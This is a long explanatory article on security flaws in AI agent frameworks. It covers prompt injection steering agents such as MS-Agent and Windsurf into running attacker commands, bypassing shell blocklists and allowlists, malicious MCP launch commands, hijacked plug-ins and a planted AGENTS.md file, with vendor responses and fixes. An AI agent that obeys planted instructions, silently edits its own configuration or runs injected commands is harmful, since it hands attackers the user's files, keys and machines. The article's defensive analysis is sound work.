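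The attacker does not need access to the agent. In Yochpaz's account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise*, the attacker can plant text in a document, a log file or research material to steer the model towards the Shell tool. When a user asks the agent to summarise the document, the model writes a command that includes some of the attacker's text. If check_safe finds no forbidden pattern, the shell runs the command with all the privileges of the MS-Agent process. The attacker could then read API keys and configuration files, install programs that survive a restart, or move on to other machines on the internal network.

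The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers report flaws to vendors. Its *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) attributes the failure to the list of patterns and calls this kind of filtering "inherently fragile", the same words Microsoft used for blocklists in Python. Yochpaz counted six layers of validation in MS-Agent, but an attack was still possible, partly because some permitted programs could run other code or send data over the network, and partly because the shell could interpret a command differently from the check.

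CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and had received no statement or patch when it published its note on 2 March. It advised people to use MS-Agent only with content they trust or have checked, to sandbox agents that have shell access or limit their privileges, and to replace the blocklist with a strict allowlist. The advice about trusted content is hard to follow because MS-Agent's advertised uses include web research.

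Some installations may have been less exposed than CERT/CC's note suggests. MS-Agent's *Tools* documentation page describes a shell executor that runs commands in a sandbox by default. Developers can switch it to a local mode, which is described there as "generally not recommended for production". However, the page does not mention check_safe, and the executor may not be the tool that Yochpaz attacked.

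There is no public evidence that ModelScope has repaired the flaw. The CVE record covers every version up to 1.6.0rc1, a test release from 6 February. Version 1.6.0 followed on 23 March, three weeks after CERT/CC's note, but ModelScope's *MS-Agent* lists only new features and improvements to existing ones. As of late July, the project's page did not mention a repair either.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2668* (2026), published on 13 July, does not list version 1.6.0 as affected. This is weak evidence of a repair, because 1.6.0 did not exist when CERT/CC set the affected range, and OSV's record lists no fixed version. As of 9 November, the copy of the CVE record held by GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database, listed no fix either. GCVE warns that a lack of evidence for a patch does not prove that none exists, and ModelScope could have changed the code without announcing it. Until someone tests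 version 1.6.0, its users should assume that it is vulnerable.

The severity score could easily lead them to put this off. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the flaw a medium score of 6.5, while both CAI flaws scored 9.6. CISA rated the damage to confidentiality and integrity as low and the damage to availability as none. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's description, in which the attacker can run any command that the MS-Agent process could run. If all three were rated high, the same formula would give 9.8. As of 3 March, CISA had recorded a public demonstration of the attack but no real attacks.

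### Why a filter and a shell disagree

A filter like check_safe reads the command before the shell rewrites it, so the program may receive different words from those the filter checked. Even in a harmless command, the shell may replace an asterisk with forty file names, or a variable name with a path. Many different lines of text can also produce the same final command, so a blocklist is as hard to complete here as it was in Python.

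A better filter could copy the shell's rules for splitting words and handling quotation marks, but it still couldn't always predict the final command, because variable values and matching file names depend on the state of the machine when the command runs. Nor can it in general determine what a command substitution will produce without running the command inside it, which is what the filter is supposed to prevent. It could refuse every line that contains a substitution, but that would also block some legitimate work.

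Even a filter that perfectly predicted the words each program receives would need to know what the program does with them. CAI's file-search tool ran a permitted program, and the harm came from one of that program's options. Some programs are interpreters for other languages, so the filter would have to understand those languages too. A list of permitted program names does not solve this, and it is weaker still if a shell reads the rest of the line. LangChain's code includes a function for this situation, *contains_dangerous_patterns*, because someone could embed other commands within ones that look safe.

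*GuardFall*, a 2026 survey by Adversa AI, which sells security products, found that 10 of 11 popular open-source agents could run harmful commands planted by an attacker. Some were vulnerable because they had no filter at all. The attacks worked only if the model complied and the agent ran commands without asking or outside its sandbox.

Running programs without a shell removes much of the disagreement between what a check inspects and what a program receives. *echo_agent 0.1.3*, a small project documented on Docs.rs, starts programs directly from a list of arguments and rejects any command that contains one of ten characters with special meaning in a shell. The check is crude, but it inspects the same words that the program receives. Developers still have to decide which programs and options to allow. Users also lose the ability to chain commands or feed one program's output into another.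 Coding agents do this all the time, which helps explain why so many frameworks keep the shell.

Bash has no equivalent of the SQLite authoriser that LlamaIndex used to check what a generated query would do. The operating system comes closest, because it checks permissions each time a program tries to open a file or start another program, however the command was written. A sandbox or a restricted account uses those checks, so it can still limit the damage when a filter misinterprets a command.

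### Whose commands, and with what authority

It is debatable whether some of these reports describe vulnerabilities, because an agent with a shell tool is meant to run commands. Docker's *Shell Tool*, the documentation for a similar tool in Docker's agent software, says the tool executes arbitrary commands in the user's environment. The tool asks for confirmation by default, but users can turn that off. It seems odd to call it a vulnerability when an agent runs a command that its user could already run.

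Command injection gives no new power to someone who works alone on their own computer and types every instruction. If they tell the agent to delete a folder, they could have deleted it themselves. But when the agent reads a web page, the page's author, who has no account on the reader's machine, can slip in a command that runs with the reader's permissions. This makes the agent a confused deputy. If a company offers the agent to the public through a chat page, even its users have no right to run commands on the company's server, but an attacker can do so by asking the agent.

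The objection does not apply to CAI's flaws. Its SSH tool was supposed to run any command the model chose on the remote machine, but the attack ran a command on the machine where CAI was installed. Its file-search tool was only supposed to find files. MS-Agent's Shell tool was built to run commands, but its developers evidently wanted to block some of them, since they wrote check_safe. ModelScope's *Security Policy* also asks people to report cases in which injected text in a prompt or document leads to unsafe use of a tool.

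CVE-2026-6603 describes code injection in two functions of AgentScope, another ModelScope framework. The functions are execute_python_code and execute_shell_command, in versions up to 1.0.18. According to GCVE, the vendor did not respond to this report either. This is a harder case because execute_shell_command is meant to run shell commands. Its developers could add a sandbox or a request for confirmation, but no improvement in how the function reads text would let it distinguish a user's command from an attacker's, because the two could be identical. The harm an attacker can do through such a function depends on whose text reaches the model and what the account running the agent is allowed to do, which are largely up to the people who deploy the agent.

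## Installing or configuring a tool can itself run a command

In CAI and MS-Agent, the attacker's command ran when the model called a tool. Many applications run a command earlier, to start the program that provides the tool. An attacker who can change this command does not need the model to call a tool, and checks on tool arguments will not catch the attack.

### How an application starts a tool server

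Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. An MCP server is a program that describes its tools to the application and runs them when the application calls them. For example, a developer can write a weather server once, and any application that supports MCP can use it.

Some servers run on another company's machines, and the application reaches them over a network. Others run on the same machine as the application, which has to start them itself. It finds the command for doing so, the launch command, in a configuration. This may be a file, a database record or a form that a user has filled in. An entry for a local weather server might look like this:

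```
{
  "weather": {
    "command": "python",
    "args": ["weather_server.py"],
    "transport": "stdio"
  }
}
```

The last line is short for standard input and output, the channels through which a program in a terminal receives typed text and prints its results. When the application reads this entry, it starts Python as a child process to run weather_server.py. The child normally has the same permissions as the application. The application writes requests to the child's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output.

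This format does not restrict the command to tool servers. Cantina, a security company, traced the code in the official MCP libraries for Python and TypeScript and found that both pass the command and its arguments from the configuration to a function that creates a process. The TypeScript library passes the arguments as a list without using a shell, like the safer version of the grep example, but anyone who can write the whole entry can still name a different program in its first field.

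The application also can't check whether a program is an MCP server without running it. It starts the program, sends a first message and waits for a reply in the right format. If the program deletes files instead of replying, the application reports that the server failed to start, but the files are already gone.

OX Security, which sells software-security products, noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users set up their own MCP server. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the OX researchers describe entering a command that did not start a valid server. GPT Researcher returned an error, but the command had run. The researchers first suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, which GPT Researcher used, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP library underneath it.

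### Who else can write the configuration

As with shell tools, the danger comes from people other than the user, in this case those who can write the configuration or get a program to write it for them. OX Security published research in April 2026 describing four families of attack, but two of its pages differ on the fourth. *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists a hidden setting, while *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists malicious entries in public registries, so there are five routes in total.

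In the simplest case, a settings page accepts any launch command. LiteLLM, which gives applications a common interface to models from many companies, let logged-in users add an MCP server by submitting a configuration, and it ran whatever command they supplied on its own host (CVE-2026-30623). OX lists version 1.83.7 as the first stable release with a fix. Langflow had a similar flaw that could be exploited without an account.

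A login requirement offers little protection if anyone can register. Registration was open on Bisheng, a open-source platform for building AI applications, and a new user could add a server and run a command. Keeping an application on a personal computer does not necessarily prevent attacks either. A victim running GPT Researcher only had to open an attacker's web page, which could then trigger a command through the victim's local copy (CVE-2025-65720).

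The developers of Flowise, another tool for building agents, had tried to prevent this by allowing only certain programs in a launch command and removing special characters. OX got around these restrictions by using an option of an allowed program to run another command (CVE-2026-40933). This is argument injection, as in CAI's file-search tool. Upsonic, an agent framework, had a similar list of allowed programs and the same weakness (CVE-2026-30625). Its developers responded by warning users about the danger.

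Both lists restricted only the first word of the command. The permitted programs included Python and a tool that downloads and runs packages, so with no limits on arguments, a command could still do almost anything.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a hidden setting in Letta, a platform for building agents with memory. Letta's settings page offered only servers that the application would reach over a network, but OX found in the source code that the software behind the page also accepted stdio servers. OX logged in, changed the browser request that tests a connection, and ran a command on Letta's production servers. DocsGPT, an application for asking questions about documents, had the same kind of flaw (CVE-2026-26015).

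Both companies have repaired their hosted services. Removing an option from a web page doesn't stop an attacker from writing the request by hand, so the software that receives the request has to reject the option too. If a hosted service never needs to start a local server for its customers, its developers can remove the code that does this.

In all these cases, an attacker sends the launch command to the application directly. In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, an attacker could instead introduce the command through the model (CVE-2026-30615). Windsurf kept its launch commands in a file that the agent could edit. In OX's demonstration, the victim copied a legitimate-looking prompt from an attacker's website. When Windsurf requested content from the site, the site returned different content from what the victim had seen, including an instruction to add an MCP server. The agent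 edited the file without showing the victim the change, and Windsurf immediately ran the new launch command.

OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim had to copy a prompt. Windsurf did not ask the user to approve the change. OX found that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked for at least one approval before editing their configuration files, so the makers of those tools did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. OX objects that a user can approve an edit without knowing what is in it. However, Cursor fixed a related flaw, which Cantina describes, by preventing its agent from writing to sensitive MCP files without approval.

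The last route goes through a registry, a public catalogue where people find MCP servers to install. OX submitted a malicious trial entry to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. A person who installs a server from a registry wants its launch command to run, and the server's own code can do the harm, so this attack does not depend on a mistake in the application. Most of these registries had weak checks, but the trial did not measure how many people would have installed the entry.

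### From six services to 200,000 instances

OX's best evidence is that its researchers ran commands on six live services with real customers. The work also led to more than 30 disclosures and at least 10 CVE numbers. Other researchers had independently reported flaws of the same kind in 2025 and 2026, including in LibreChat, a chat application, and MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. Many developers, then, have probably let untrusted text reach a launch command.

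The larger numbers are much less certain. OX counts more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", but none of its three pages explains how it got from the first number to the second. A publicly accessible server is exposed to this attack only if an outsider can influence a launch command, and OX did not demonstrate this for all the machines in either figure.

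OX also cites more than 150 million downloads, but one developer or automated build can download a library many times. Many applications built with these libraries may take launch commands only from their developer, so OX's claim that any developer who builds on Anthropic's MCP libraries inherits the exposure is too broad.

In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Abderrahmane Smimite gives a counterexample from his own project, CISO Assistant, which includes an MCP server for managing security and compliance records. Other applications start this server, but it never starts an MCP server itself and has no setting for a launch command, so OX's technique would not work against it even though it runs on MCP software. Smimite still found other things to fix, such as a sample configuration that stored a long-lived access token in plain text.

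Smimite accepts that the flaw is realistic and serious but thinks OX's headline makes the finding sound broader than it is. Smimite blames the applications that start servers and trust their configuration too much. Penligent, a security company, similarly says that a local application has to start a server somehow, and that the danger depends on whether the command comes from a fixed template that developers have reviewed or from text that someone submits.

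### Whether the library should prevent it

OX asked Anthropic to change the official libraries. It suggested that developers define the permitted launch commands in advance, so that users can only choose from a list. It also suggested that the libraries run arbitrary commands only if developers switch on a setting whose name makes the danger obvious, such as "allow_unsafe_command_execution".

Anthropic declined and, according to ITPro, told OX that it did not consider the behaviour "a valid security vulnerability" because changing the file requires the user's explicit permission. That reasoning applies to a coding assistant that asks before it edits its own configuration, but not to LiteLLM or Letta, where the person submitting the configuration may be the attacker, or to Windsurf, which did not ask. OX also reports Anthropic's broader answer that the design is a secure default and that developers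 are responsible for checking what they pass to it.

LangChain likewise said its adapter's behaviour was expected. OX lists other organisations that rejected its reports, including Amazon and NVIDIA. Vendors gave three kinds of reason for the rejections. Some said their products were meant to let users run code. Some said they only supplied the connection, so developers who used it were responsible for security. Others said the code ran in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data but points out that an attacker could still use the service's computers to mine cryptocurrency or relay network traffic.

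A good argument for Anthropic's position is that the library receives a program's name and some arguments, with no record of who wrote them. The same command might come from a developer's reviewed file or a stranger's web request, and only the application has the information to tell which. Python's function for starting programs has the same limitation. LiteLLM's repair also shows that an application's developers can fix the problem without waiting for a change to MCP.

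But the number of separate teams that made this mistake supports OX's argument that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger themselves. Better defaults eventually made SQL injection rare, and a library can have a better default even if it can't distinguish good commands from bad ones.

OX proposes a setting with an alarming name. The name would not stop a developer from switching the setting on to get a feature working, but it would make the decision visible to anyone reviewing the code. OX's summary also suggests a command allowlist in the official libraries, but OX showed at Flowise and Upsonic that such a list is weak unless it also covers the commands' arguments.

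The predefined list, which Cantina also recommends, is the most convincing option. A user would select "weather server", and the application would look up the entire launch command in a list that the user cannot edit. Applications need different servers, so developers would still have to write the list for each one. But the MCP libraries could make the list the default way to start a server and require extra code for anything else.

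Anthropic later changed its security policy. ITPro reports that the updated policy advises caution with MCP adapters, especially those that use stdio, and leaves developers responsible for securing the code. OX replied that this shifted the blame instead of making the protocol safer.

The wider MCP project has been open about what stdio does. Cantina quotes the maintainers' notes from a meeting on 31 March 2026, about two weeks before OX published: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." In its security policy, as it stood in July, the MCP project warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". The project does not treat a malicious local server's ability to run code as a vulnerability in itself, because someone has already started that server. It does count sandbox escapes and injection flaws in the official libraries as vulnerabilities. This passage is mainly about attacks between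 an application and a server it has already started, so it does not directly settle OX's complaint, which is about who chose the server.

The project's *MCP client security requirements for local server installation* covers applications that install local servers with one click. To counter attackers who distribute malicious configurations through links or by deceiving users, it requires the application to show the full command and get the user's explicit consent before running it. According to Cantina, the project's security guidance also requires a clear warning that the operation may be dangerous.

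This rule would have addressed the silent edit in Windsurf if Windsurf had applied it to servers its agent added. It would not have protected Letta, because the attacker would have been the one looking at the consent screen. The operator of a hosted service has to decide which commands customers may run.

These rules and warnings do not change what the library does with a launch command. Anthropic would also no longer decide on a technical change alone. The maintainers at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), held in early April, came from AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Model Context Protocol project may still add stronger protection, since it lists the isolation of stdio processes as a shared subject for its security and transport groups.

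### Plug-ins that change after review

A user who reads the full launch command may still learn little from it. If the command downloads and starts a package, the user sees the package's name but not its code, which may change later.

Plug-ins for coding agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for distributing them. According to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), these plug-ins can contain MCP server configurations, and can therefore launch commands. They can also contain skills, which are files of instructions that an agent reads for a particular kind of task. The article also reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files, and that the attacks succeeded about 96% of the time in Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% of the time in Qwen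 Code.

People usually find plug-ins in a marketplace, a catalogue that points to the repository where each author keeps the code. A marketplace can review a plug-in before listing it, but the author can change the repository afterwards. Marketplaces address this by pinning a plug-in to the commit (saved version of the code) that they reviewed. They record the commit's 40-character Git identifier, and the agent is supposed to install only that commit.

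AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how pinning failed in Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR, which sells security products for agent plug-ins and runs its own marketplace, found that the agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit they had received. Because Git lets repository owners choose branch names, someone who controlled the repository could exploit a clash between names to make Git supply different code. The agent would then install the attacker's code and report that it had installed the reviewed version.

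The developers had treated the identifier as an exact value, but Git treated it as a name that might refer to more than one thing. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a short fix: after the download, the agent should check which commit it has and stop if that does not match the pin. A marketplace can't make this check for the agent. It can refuse repositories on services that allow confusing branch names, but AIR says this would exclude services that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI, where the flaw worked slightly differently.

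AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a victim who already has the plug-in does not have to do anything. But the attacker must control the plug-in's repository, perhaps by stealing the maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned project. AIR's figure of millions of affected agents therefore refers to agents with the flaw, most of which may never have had a plug-in from a hostile repository.

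An attacker could plausibly gain control of a repository. AIR says that in earlier research, 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. In another experiment, it published a malicious skill of its own and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. These are the company's own figures, and it has a commercial interest in the problem. But unlike OX's registry trial, the second experiment tested whether people would install a malicious listing.

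AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an independent review of the case, compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages in late September:

| Agent | Repair | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes do not mention the flaw |
| OpenAI Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The list of changes mentions a check on pinned plug-ins |
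| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub's documentation describes pinned plug-ins as safe from branch changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the vendors had published an advisory. Claude Code's users got a fix three months before AIR's publication, but the release notes gave them no reason to update quickly. Until GitHub fixes Copilot, its users have to trust the owner of each plug-in's repository as well as the marketplace that reviewed the plug-in.

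### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

An attacker may not need a plug-in if an agent takes instructions from an ordinary text file. Coding agents such as Codex look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start. Developers use this file to explain how a project works, for example which tests to run. The agent follows it without the user repeating the instructions.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. Forever Security sells protection for computers that run agents. Its software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a package already known to be malicious, before any of the attacker's code ran. The researchers traced the instruction to install the package to the AGENTS.md file, which was in the customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering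 notes.

The file told the agent to rewrite its own configuration. According to Forever Security, the agent could then install malware or hand over the token that keeps the user logged in. A configuration change is more serious than a single bad command because it remains after the session ends. As with Windsurf, if an agent can edit the settings it uses to start programs, one successful prompt injection can add a command that runs again later.

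The researchers do not know how the file got onto the customer's computer. They suspect it came from a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking and choose the file's name. Operating systems normally stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they do not restrict text files this way.

To test the idea, the researchers built a web page that saved the original file to the Downloads folder of an isolated virtual machine. When they started Codex there, it followed the instructions and ran the malicious package. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. These tests are good evidence that a website could carry out the whole attack, but not that one did in the customer's case. Marc David (2026) makes the same distinction in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, but Forever Security's subtitle, which refers to attackers dropping instructions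 into Downloads folders "From the Web", treats the suspected route as established.

The post's estimate of how many people are exposed is also hard to interpret. The post says that about half of the security company's customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but elsewhere it gives half as the share of companies whose employees use coding agents at all. Both can be true only if almost every company with a coding agent has someone who runs it in Downloads. The figures also come from only that security company's customers and count companies rather than people.

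OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce this risk, although Forever Security says they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as designed. An agent could refuse to take instructions automatically from a folder that websites can write to, or ask the user first. It could also require approval for any change to its own configuration, as Cursor does for its MCP files. These measures would not make every instruction file safe, because an attacker can also put one in a repository that a developer downloads on purpose. David advises people never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they do not control, and to treat instruction files as carefully as code they are about to run.

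## Tools that hold more authority than the task needs

A tool can check every argument correctly and still do serious harm if its developer gave it too much authority. An assistant that can delete files may delete the wrong ones because an attacker planted an instruction or the model misinterpreted a harmless request. OWASP calls this risk "excessive agency" and includes in it any damaging action that follows from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever the cause. Limiting a tool's authority therefore also reduces the harm from the model's mistakes, which a filter for prompt injection does not address.

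### Functions, reach and identity

OWASP illustrates the risk with an assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the developer chose a plug-in that can also send them. A malicious email makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP suggests a remedy for each of its three causes of excessive agency: a plug-in with no function for sending mail would remove the excessive functionality, a read-only login to the mail service would remove the excessive permissions, and making the user press "send" on every message would remove the excessive autonomy.

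A tool can have excessive permissions in two ways. A tool that reads a product database may log in with an account that can also change and delete records. The developer can fix this by giving the tool an account with fewer permissions. A tool that opens the current user's documents may log in with an account that can open everyone's. Restricting that account does not solve the problem, because the tool serves every user and must be able to open all their documents. The tool has to act with the permissions of the user making the request, which Tymshare's compiler could not do.

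| Fault | Example | OWASP's term | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can call a function that the task does not need | A tool for reading documents can also delete them | Excessive functionality | Remove the function, or stop offering it to the model |
| A needed function reaches too far | A tool for reading a database can also change it | Excessive permissions | Narrow the account, the folders or the addresses |
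| The tool uses its own authority instead of the user's | A tool for one person's documents can open everyone's | Excessive permissions | Use access that the user has delegated |

The boundaries between these categories are not exact. OWASP classifies a plug-in that should run one shell command but accepts others as excessive functionality, though it could equally be seen as a needed function that allows too much. The classification matters less than choosing a repair that fits the problem.

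Human approval is the remedy for excessive autonomy, but it leaves the tool's authority unchanged and relies on a person to supervise the tool. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test by OX Security in which a standing approval covered more than the user intended.

### The file-transfer helper in Semantic Kernel

CVE-2026-25592, the second flaw that Microsoft disclosed in Semantic Kernel, involved a function that was not needed and had no limit on what it could reach. The flaw involved SessionsPythonPlugin, a plug-in that runs Python code written by the model in a sandbox on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The sandbox's file system is separate from that of the host, where the agent runs. Developers sometimes need to move files between the two, so the plug-in includes upload and download functions that run on the host.

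In Semantic Kernel's .NET version, developers make a function available to the model by labeling it [KernelFunction]. Someone had accidentally given this label to the download helper, DownloadFileAsync. This let the model supply the path where the helper saves the downloaded file on the host, and the helper did not check that path. The missing check would have mattered less if only a developer's own code could supply the path.

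An attacker who could inject a prompt needed two tool calls. The first ran code in the sandbox to create a malicious file, which was harmless there. The second called the helper to save that file on the host, in a folder from which Windows starts programs at sign-in, so the attacker's program ran the next time someone signed in. The attacker did not have to break the sandbox's isolation, because the host fetched the file.

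The upload helper had the reverse flaw, in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could make it copy a private file, such as an SSH key, into the sandbox. Code written by the model could then read the file. The attacker would still have needed a way to get its contents out of the sandbox, perhaps through the model's reply or a network connection.

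Microsoft removed the label from the download helper and says that this change alone broke the whole chain. An injected prompt can still make the model create a malicious file in the sandbox. But the framework no longer gives the model a tool to save that file on the host, so the file stays in the sandbox, where it is harmless.

Microsoft also added a check for developers who call the helper from their own code. It works out the full path before comparing it with a list of permitted folders, because a path can begin in a permitted folder but lead outside it. With this check alone, an attacker could still have used an injected prompt to write files in the permitted folders, and possibly to overwrite existing files there.

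The upload helper received similar protection, but developers must turn it on. Microsoft names .NET version 1.71.0 as the fixed release. It gives no fixed version for the Python upload flaw, so teams that use the Python helper should check how their copy handles paths. For people who cannot upgrade, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) suggests a filter that inspects each call to either helper and allows only listed paths. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 9 February, three days after the flaw became public.

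*CVE-2026-25592* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the flaw a score of 9.9 and classifies it as path traversal, which lets someone reach files outside the intended folder. This classification covers the unchecked path but not the accidental label, so a developer who searched only for path traversal could easily miss a similar labeling mistake elsewhere. Developers can also print the list of tools that an application sends to the model and check why each one is there.

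### Three folders or three hundred

Removing a function does not help when the task needs it. The damage then depends on whose authority the tool uses, as an invented example shows.

Priya is allowed to read three of her company's 300 project folders. The company's AI assistant reads files with a tool that logs in to the file store through a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person). The tool uses the same account for every employee, so the account can read all 300 folders.

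A supplier sends Priya a document with a hidden instruction to find the salary files and send their contents to an outside address. When Priya asks for a summary, the model follows the hidden instruction and calls the file tool with the path of a folder that Priya is not allowed to read. The file store checks the service account's permissions, not Priya's, and returns the files. The service account can read 300 folders and Priya can read 3, so the injected request can reach 297 folders that Priya cannot open directly. Even without the injection, Priya could have reached them by asking the assistant.

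Now suppose the tool uses a delegated token. Priya signs in to the company's login service and allows the assistant to read files on her behalf. The service issues a token, a string that the tool sends to the file store with each request. The token shows that the request is on Priya's behalf, so the file store applies her permissions. If the model requests the salary files, the file store denies access.

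| What the tool presents to the file store | Folders it can read | Folders beyond Priya's own access |
|---|---|---|
| The service account | 300 | 297 |
| Priya's delegated token | 3 | 0 |
| A delegated token for one folder | 1 | 0 |

The supplier, who has no access of their own, can still try to steal from Priya's three folders. If the task concerns only one folder, a token limited to that folder reduces the possible loss further. Delegation protects less when the user has broad access. An assistant acting for an executive who may read 290 folders can read all 290. If 100 employees open the same poisoned document, the attacker may eventually reach every folder that any of them can read, although each attack has to succeed separately.

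The company could keep the service account and have the tool check Priya's permissions before each request. This works if the check is correct and the tool gets Priya's identity from her login. If the tool took the user's name as an argument from the model, an injected prompt could supply another user's name.

The same mistake can occur with less obvious arguments, such as the order numbers that the shop's chatbot accepted from anyone. A server may issue an identifier for something like a shopping cart and later receive it back as a tool argument. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that the server store each such identifier with the user's verified identity and reject it if anyone else presents it.

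Some jobs, such as a nightly report, run when no user is present, so they need their own account. The most the company can do is limit that account's permissions to what the job needs.

### Servers that fetch any address

Tools that fetch web pages can reach every machine that their server can contact over the network. An attacker who can choose the address may be able to carry out server-side request forgery, the flaw in the concert-ticket experiment. The target in that experiment was an administrative interface, but an attacker can also target a metadata service, which many cloud providers use to supply credentials to programs running on their machines.

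*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations had fixed this type of flaw in their MCP servers by October 2026: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five flaws.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned the text that users could supply, but it followed redirects without checking where they led, according to Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). A redirect is a reply that sends the requester to another address, so an attacker could supply a path on a permitted site that redirected the server to an internal machine. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and had a severity score of 8.0.

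JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documentation. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation introduced the flaw. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform also fetched addresses it was given. Weaviate's fix limited certain settings to Google's own servers, which is a good solution when a tool needs only a few destinations.

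Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams sharing no code or owner would all make the same mistake. These five cases fit the prediction, but they do not show how common the flaw is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it. Most of the details come from Mohiuddin's account, though Google's record independently confirms one case. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings, including one for veterans' claims.

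A tool that has to fetch pages from the whole web cannot be limited to a short list of sites. It can refuse internal addresses, but checking the domain name in the link is not enough, because an attacker who controls the domain can point it to a public machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later (DNS rebinding). The draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026, the same author as Mohiuddin) recommends checking the IP address when the tool connects and again after every redirect. The operator should also restrict the server's network access from outside the program, so that a mistake in the check does not expose internal machines.

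Request forgery is worse when the server attaches its own credentials to the request. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes such a flaw, CVE-2026-26118. An attacker who could talk to an agent connected to the server could give a tool a web address in place of an Azure resource name. The server would contact that address and might include the token for its managed identity, Azure's version of a service account. The attacker could then use the token directly.

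Microsoft fixed the flaw in March and scored it 8.8, but the score doesn't measure how much a particular customer could lose. The attacker gained only the permissions of that one identity, without wider administrative rights. In the invented company, the attacker could use the token to open all 300 folders if the identity had the service account's access, but only a few if the operator had restricted the identity's permissions.

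*Otto Support*, by Bishop Fox, a company that sells security testing, describes two flaws in mcp-atlassian, a popular server for Atlassian's workplace software. The first, a request forgery flaw, let an attacker on the same network redirect the server's requests. The second was an unchecked file path that let a tool for downloading attachments write files anywhere on the machine, much like Semantic Kernel's helper. Together they let the attacker run code without logging in. The developers fixed the request forgery in version 0.17.0 by restricting the permitted domains.

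Bishop Fox also covers MarkItDown, Microsoft's tool for converting documents to plain text. Its MCP server accepted any address, including those of local files. The recommended fix was to make the server reachable only from its own machine. This blocks connections from other machines, but an injected prompt could still make the user's own agent send the server a harmful address.

### How MCP's authorization rules developed

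An MCP server can apply a user's permissions only if it knows who the user is. The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no rules for identifying users. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the changes since then.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Developers choose their own method, if any |
| March 2025 | Adds a framework that uses OAuth 2.1 |
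| June 2025 | Requires applications to name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Recommends a new way for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Discourages the older way and adds a check on the source of login responses |

OAuth is a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. A website that asks to read someone's online calendar usually uses it. *Authorization* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, applies OAuth to MCP in several steps.

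The application first contacts the MCP server without a token. The server rejects the request, and its reply includes directions to an authorization server, which handles logins. The application identifies itself to that server and opens a browser window, where the user signs in and approves the request. The authorization server returns a temporary code, which the application exchanges for a token. The application must name the MCP server both when it requests approval and when it exchanges the code. It then sends the token with every call to the MCP server, which must check that the authorization server issued the token for it and not for another service.

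A token also has scopes, which are labels for what it permits, such as "files:read". The server should list the scopes needed for the current request, and the application should ask for no others. If the user later wants to change a file, the server can reject that request and respond that it requires "files:write". The application then requests a new token with both scopes.

This procedure follows least privilege at the start of a session, but less closely as work continues. Applications keep their earlier scopes when they add new ones, so a token tends to gain permissions, and the procedure has no step for dropping a scope the user no longer needs. If the server does not specify which scopes a request needs, an application may also ask for every scope the server advertises. That list is meant to be minimal under the specification, but the server's developer decides what goes on it. A single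 scope can also be broad: "files:read" could cover three folders or 300, depending on how the server implements it.

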